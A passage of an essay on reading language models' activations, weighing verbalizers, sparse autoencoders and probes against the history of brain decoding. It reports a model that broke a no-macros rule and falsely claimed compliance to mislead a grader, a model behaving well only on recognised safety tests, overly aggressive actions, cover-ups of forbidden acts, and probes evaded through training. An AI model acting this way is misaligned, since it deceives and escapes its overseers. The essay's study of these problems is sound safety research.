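Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best in the cases where people need it least. A reader can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but a claim about the model's motives is harder to check. When Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros in a program, it also added a line stating that it had used none, and the descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead a grader. A reader can confirm from the program that the model broke the rule, but can't confirm the motive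 from anything outside the model.

They compare this with a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and many people then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell these reasons were wrong because they had a record of the choice. There is usually no such record of an AI system's hidden motive.

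Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried to reduce invention by dividing the work between two models. The first turns an activation back into the text that produced it, and the second answers questions using only the rebuilt text. They rewarded the first model for getting the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers right. Using activations from the open model Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the methods on a scale from 0 to 1:

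| Method | Main idea | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Best version of the new method | 0.63 | 0.62 |

People can inspect the rebuilt text and see where an answer came from. But the method is designed to recover the original text, which an auditor usually already has.

### Whose knowledge comes out

Information about a model is privileged if people can get it only by looking inside the model and not from the text it received. Li and colleagues doubted that published tests of verbalizers measured this. They examined Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning, the training method from which activation oracles developed. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model only the text and the question, with no activation. These are the average shares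 of correct answers for two open models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The activations gave no advantage. A verbalizer could recover the words "United States" from an activation and then supply "dollar" from what it learned in training. These tests could not have detected this, though the result does not prove that it happened.

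Li and colleagues therefore trained a target model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and games. Both methods scored zero on every question when given activations from prompts about these people. The researchers then trained the verbalizer on the same kind of facts, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and its scores rose to between 15% and 47%.

In the last test, the verbalizer had learned facts about the people but the target model had not, so a faithful translation would have contained none of those facts. The scores still ranged from 12% to 50%, about as high as when the target model had learned them, so the facts evidently came from the verbalizer.

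Karvonen and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this work by running a similar test on their oracles. They assigned the facts at random, so that a name gave no clue to a person's favourite food, and the oracles had not been trained on any of them. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained verbalizer and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. At least some of these answers must have come from the activations. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the information these models had.

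Nobody ran these tests on NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer is also a complete language model with its own knowledge, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could infer things the activation does not contain.

### Blind spots and false confidence

One might expect an oracle to become better at reading a particular model after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that it can become worse at the very thing an auditor wants to know. They trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it, and then trained oracles on different models. In the clearest case, the oracles named a model's secret word at these rates:

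| What the oracle was trained on | Correct |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A simple classifier could still find the word inside the oracle, but the oracle did not write it. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped to answer a question. The differences were smaller for models that refused to talk about their secret at all. If the effect is general, auditors should prefer an oracle trained on a version of the model without the secret, but they may not have one.

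An oracle also gives little warning when it is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues noted that their oracles often answered even when confidence was low. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and found them right on 17% to 65% of the samples. When the researchers asked the oracles to give their confidence as a number, the numbers carried no useful information. One oracle gave 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer about the same secret word.

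It worked better to ask the question 20 times, with some randomness, and measure confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. For the same two answers, this gave 75% confidence in the correct one and 10% in the incorrect one. The most accurate method was to have the oracle score a list of 20 possible words, which more than doubled accuracy in the best case. But this method identifies a word from a known list, which an auditor looking for an unknown motive would not have.

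### Telling a true account from a close rival

Someone who uses descriptions to oversee a model must be able to reject an account that is nearly right. Denamganaï tested this with NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on more than 90 conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones with one or two claims changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description.

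Denamganaï scored the judge by its gain over a null-signal control, in which it received the description of a different conversation:

gain = (score − control score) ÷ (perfect score − control score).

If the control score is 50% and the judge scores 56%, the gain is 6 ÷ 50 = 12%. The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%. When it read an activation oracle's answer, the gain was 19%, little better than with the descriptions.

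The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of between 58% and 74% for Qwen. The NLAs conveyed the general subject but lost most of the details, like the image decoders that recovered a picture's category and little else. These were small models, and Anthropic's larger NLAs may preserve more.

An overseer could get the particulars from the conversation anyway, so Denamganaï also tested something that the conversation does not reveal. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect when it had. The NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who relied on them recovered little information about whether it had caused the answer.

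## Which of the old obstacles apply to artificial networks

In Denamganaï's test, a simple classifier found information in the activations that the English descriptions left out. The measurement was not at fault, because the activations were exact copies. Artificial networks lack several of the obstacles that held back people who tried to read the brain, but they share the others:

| Obstacle | In a brain | In an artificial network |
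|---|---|---|
| Weak, mixed signals | A scalp electrode adds up a great many cells, and the skull blurs the result | Absent: researchers can copy every number |
| Unknown wiring | Nobody has a full wiring diagram of a human brain | Absent: a file lists the strength of every connection |
| States that never repeat exactly | The response to one picture varies from viewing to viewing | Absent: the same input gives the same activations |
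| No way to change one part alone | A surgeon's electrode affects many cells at once | Absent: researchers can alter one number and run the network again |
| Distributed codes | Each cell takes part in many items | Present |
| Content that depends on use | A signal may carry information that the animal ignores | Present, but easier to test |
| No independent record of the thought | Often only the person's own report | Present, unless researchers planted the thought |
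| A reader with expectations | Language models and image generators fill gaps | Present |

Brain researchers had to do a great deal of work to overcome obstacles that are absent in artificial networks. Berger had to rule out many other sources for the waves he recorded, and Dawson had to average hundreds of recordings to see one small response. A researcher can run a sentence through a network twice and get the same numbers, apart from rounding. If she then changes one number and the output changes, she knows that her change caused it.

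Only people who have the weights can do this. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) could not directly repeat one of Anthropic's experiments because nobody outside the company has the model's weights.

### A microchip with nothing hidden

Full access to a system is not necessarily enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour and applied standard methods from neuroscience. Because people designed the chip, Jonas and Kording could check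 every finding against how it actually works.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a simulated chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any program may need, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call those that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". The finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

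Jonas and Kording also recorded when each transistor switched on, as if it were a nerve cell firing. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a brain. The rhythms were by-products of the computation, and trying to decipher them would have revealed little about the games.

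Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip works. An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the methods produced this explanation.

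Jonas and Kording lacked control over the task and a theory of what to look for. They write that disabling transistors would have taught them far more if they could have chosen the exact code the chip ran, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that chips have them. They also simulated only the first ten seconds of each game. The study therefore shows only that common methods can miss the explanation even with complete data, not that access is useless.

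People who study language models can choose the input, which puts them in a better position. But no engineer designed the mechanisms inside a trained network, so there is no diagram to check an explanation against.

### Three features in two units

From about 2014, researchers found units in image networks that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a car. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares them to the brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston. Other units responded to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks.

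On this account, a feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. Two units give a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. A network can still fit three features into the plane by placing them 120 degrees apart:

bicycle = (1, 0)

dog = (−0.5, 0.87)

house = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither unit stands for one thing. The first is positive for a bicycle and negative for a dog or a house. If several features are present, their numbers add up. The small networks encode and read back features by

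x = W f and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, the columns of W are the three directions, and x is the activation. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each number in x by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adds the results. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and b is an adjustment, 0 in this example.

| Features present | Activation | Bicycle, dog, house before ReLU | After ReLU |
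|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bicycle and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If they occur independently and each is present in 1% of texts, two or more will occur together in about 3 texts out of 10,000. That rises to half of all texts if each feature is present in half of them.

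Training produces such arrangements on its own. As features become rarer, the small networks pack more of them into the same units, in triangles, pentagons and other shapes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlap as distortion that comes with greater capacity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a simple reader, which only multiplies and adds, can recover every combination of active features only if the number of units grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Twice as many active features therefore require nearly four times as many units.

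*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that it is very unclear how far its findings apply to real networks. If they do, looking at one unit of a language model reveals as little as recording from one brain cell in a distributed code.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites each activation as a much longer list, most of which must be zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. A common version of its training minimises

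(rebuilding error)² + penalty × (sum of the numbers in the list),

where the numbers in the list cannot be negative. In the example above, a good autoencoder would rewrite (0.5, 0.87) as (1, 1, 0), with one place each for bicycle, dog and house. Nobody tells it what the places mean. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts that activate each place and give it a label.

The method's results caused great excitement in 2023 and 2024. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One represented musical genres that express discontent. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Yet Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

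By 2025 much of the enthusiasm for the method had faded. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind made it a lower priority. They had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. The rebuilt activations still differed from the originals, and nobody knew how small the difference had to be. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing this error, and now thinks it should have tested earlier whether the features were useful.

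Simple methods often did better than complex ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in Anthropic's safety tests, but it was recognising them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from its activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did not beat this method.

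Labels were also less exact than they looked. According to Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026), different teams got different maps of the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. But the method remains useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues credit it with uncovering a hidden goal and showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Anthropic used it in 2026 to investigate why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions.

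In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) doubts that artificial networks mix unrelated features much in the first place. He helped find the example that introduced superposition, an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into units for dogs, but he now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those units. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, nearly all the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. In his preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. He attributes much of the remaining mixture to units expanding what they detect, as when one that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

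Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how he defines a single function and whether he includes weak responses. If he is right, individual units are much more informative than most researchers believed. But identifying a unit with one clear function is not enough to read a whole thought, because a concept may still involve many units, and a researcher must still learn each unit's function from examples, as Quiroga's team did with the Aniston cell.

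### What a feature is for

A correct label on a feature doesn't show what the network does with that feature. Alexander describes a case in which this mattered. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active when Mythos Preview took aggressive actions. The model became more aggressive when Anthropic's researchers blocked these features, although blocking them had looked like a way to make it safer. The features had apparently been part of reasoning that restrained the model, such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

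Dennett's example of the locust's unused wing signals raises the same problem. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind, argues that detecting strategic deception inside a model probably requires first working out how a description like "deceiving" relates to the model's mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly want researchers to examine the concepts and assumptions behind their explanations.

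Artificial networks have an advantage here because researchers can test what a feature does by changing it. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, labels a direction "France" if moving the activation that way makes the model more likely to say "France" later, averaged over many prompts. When asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the model represented "France" in this sense without writing it. When researchers replaced this representation with the one for "China", the model answered "yuan". This is much better evidence than a correlation because the change affected the answer in the expected way.

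However, the lens captures only part of a concept. Alexander quotes Anthropic's finding that this part typically accounts for 6% to 7% of the variance in the concept's representation. The readings are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that works mostly by discarding groups of activations that produce poor readings.

Changing one part of a network can also mislead researchers about what that part does. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point to self-repair, in which other parts compensate when one is removed, so the output may hardly change even though the missing part normally matters. Brains do something similar after an injury, which is one reason it was hard to infer a region's function from the effects of damage.

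### Checking a reading without a record

Horikawa could check a description against the video a volunteer was recalling, but researchers usually have no such reference for an activation. They might ask the model what it was thinking, as Penfield asked his patients, but Singh and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown that models can report their own states.

In one of the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its own activations, an apparent sign of self-knowledge. They found that a simple classifier could predict the labels equally well from the input words alone. When they made the labels independent of the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

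Singh and colleagues also followed up an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported an insertion in this condition too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without being able to tell where it came from. Neither result proves that models cannot examine their own states, but models' reports about those states are not yet an independent check.

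The best substitute is to plant the thought, as Liu and Ramirez did with mice. Researchers who train a secret or a motive into a model know what they should find. But a motive planted in a few weeks may differ from one that develops over a model's whole training.

Without a record, a reader's expectations can determine what a result seems to mean. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give two examples in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer, and they often looked convincing. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. This null-signal control had much the same outcome as Wood's removal of the prism. In 2021 another team found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of a language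 model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences.

### An MRI for AI

In April 2025 Amodei predicted that within five to ten years researchers would have a true "MRI for AI", a check-up likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. His main argument is that behaviour is a poor test for deception, because a deceptive system would behave well when it mattered. He likens relying on behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He also cited recent progress, such as a traced chain of features leading from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

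EEG gives this hope some support, because it became a good test for epilepsy even though it failed as a way to read thoughts. But doctors could compare the recordings with visible seizures. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, which left little to compare a scan of a model with. There are more cases now. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. But detection is still far from reliable. Even with natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's auditors usually failed to find a planted motive.

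Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is a mistake. They regard a language model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind might take a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size, and would leave out the unusual cases where accidents tend to happen. They would rather study patterns across many units and adjust those directly. The subtraction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 is much closer to this approach than to reverse-engineering.

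The history of decoding also supports them to some extent, since researchers reconstructed pictures and sentences without understanding how the brain produces them. However, a diagnosis does not have to summarise a whole model, just as a blood test does not summarise a whole body. The failures of brain research also cannot show that a network's mechanisms are beyond reach, because nobody had full access to a brain. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a chip whose mechanisms students learn every year, and the methods missed those mechanisms. A poor record may therefore reflect poor methods, which is roughly what Cammarata now argues about networks.

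In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He argues that people who reject behavioural tests as unreliable rarely hold interpretability to the same standard. Researchers may find evidence of deception in a model, but proving that a model is not deceptive is extremely hard, because they may have missed something. He recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, alongside methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

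The arithmetic shows both the value and the limits of this. If one method catches 60% of deceptive models and an unrelated method catches 50%, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

If the second method only catches models that the first already catches, the total stays at 60%. Nanda suggests 99.9% as a possible standard of high reliability. Reaching it would take eight methods that each caught 60% and failed independently of one another, and it is hard to think of eight such methods.

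Anthropic has since moved closer to his position. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. Tools that look inside the model are therefore needed more urgently, but they are no more accurate as a result. Alexander reports that when OpenAI was criticized for weakening the written reasoning of GPT-6, specialists warned that interpretability was not good enough to replace it.

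Some people think this practical turn gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) includes the complaint that if researchers judge every tool by its score on a task, they will keep whatever beats a simple baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Jonas and Kording's work on the chip gives this complaint some support, because their summary patterns would have scored well at tracking the clock while explaining almost nothing. Nanda and his colleagues would answer that a task can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

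We can learn little from brain research about models that change in response to being read. Volunteers could disrupt the story decoder by silently naming animals, but nobody had spent years training their brains against a decoder. Developers could unintentionally train a network against a probe. Alexander explains that if they penalise a model whenever a probe detects a concept that still helps the model earn rewards, training may move the concept to a direction that the probe does not measure.
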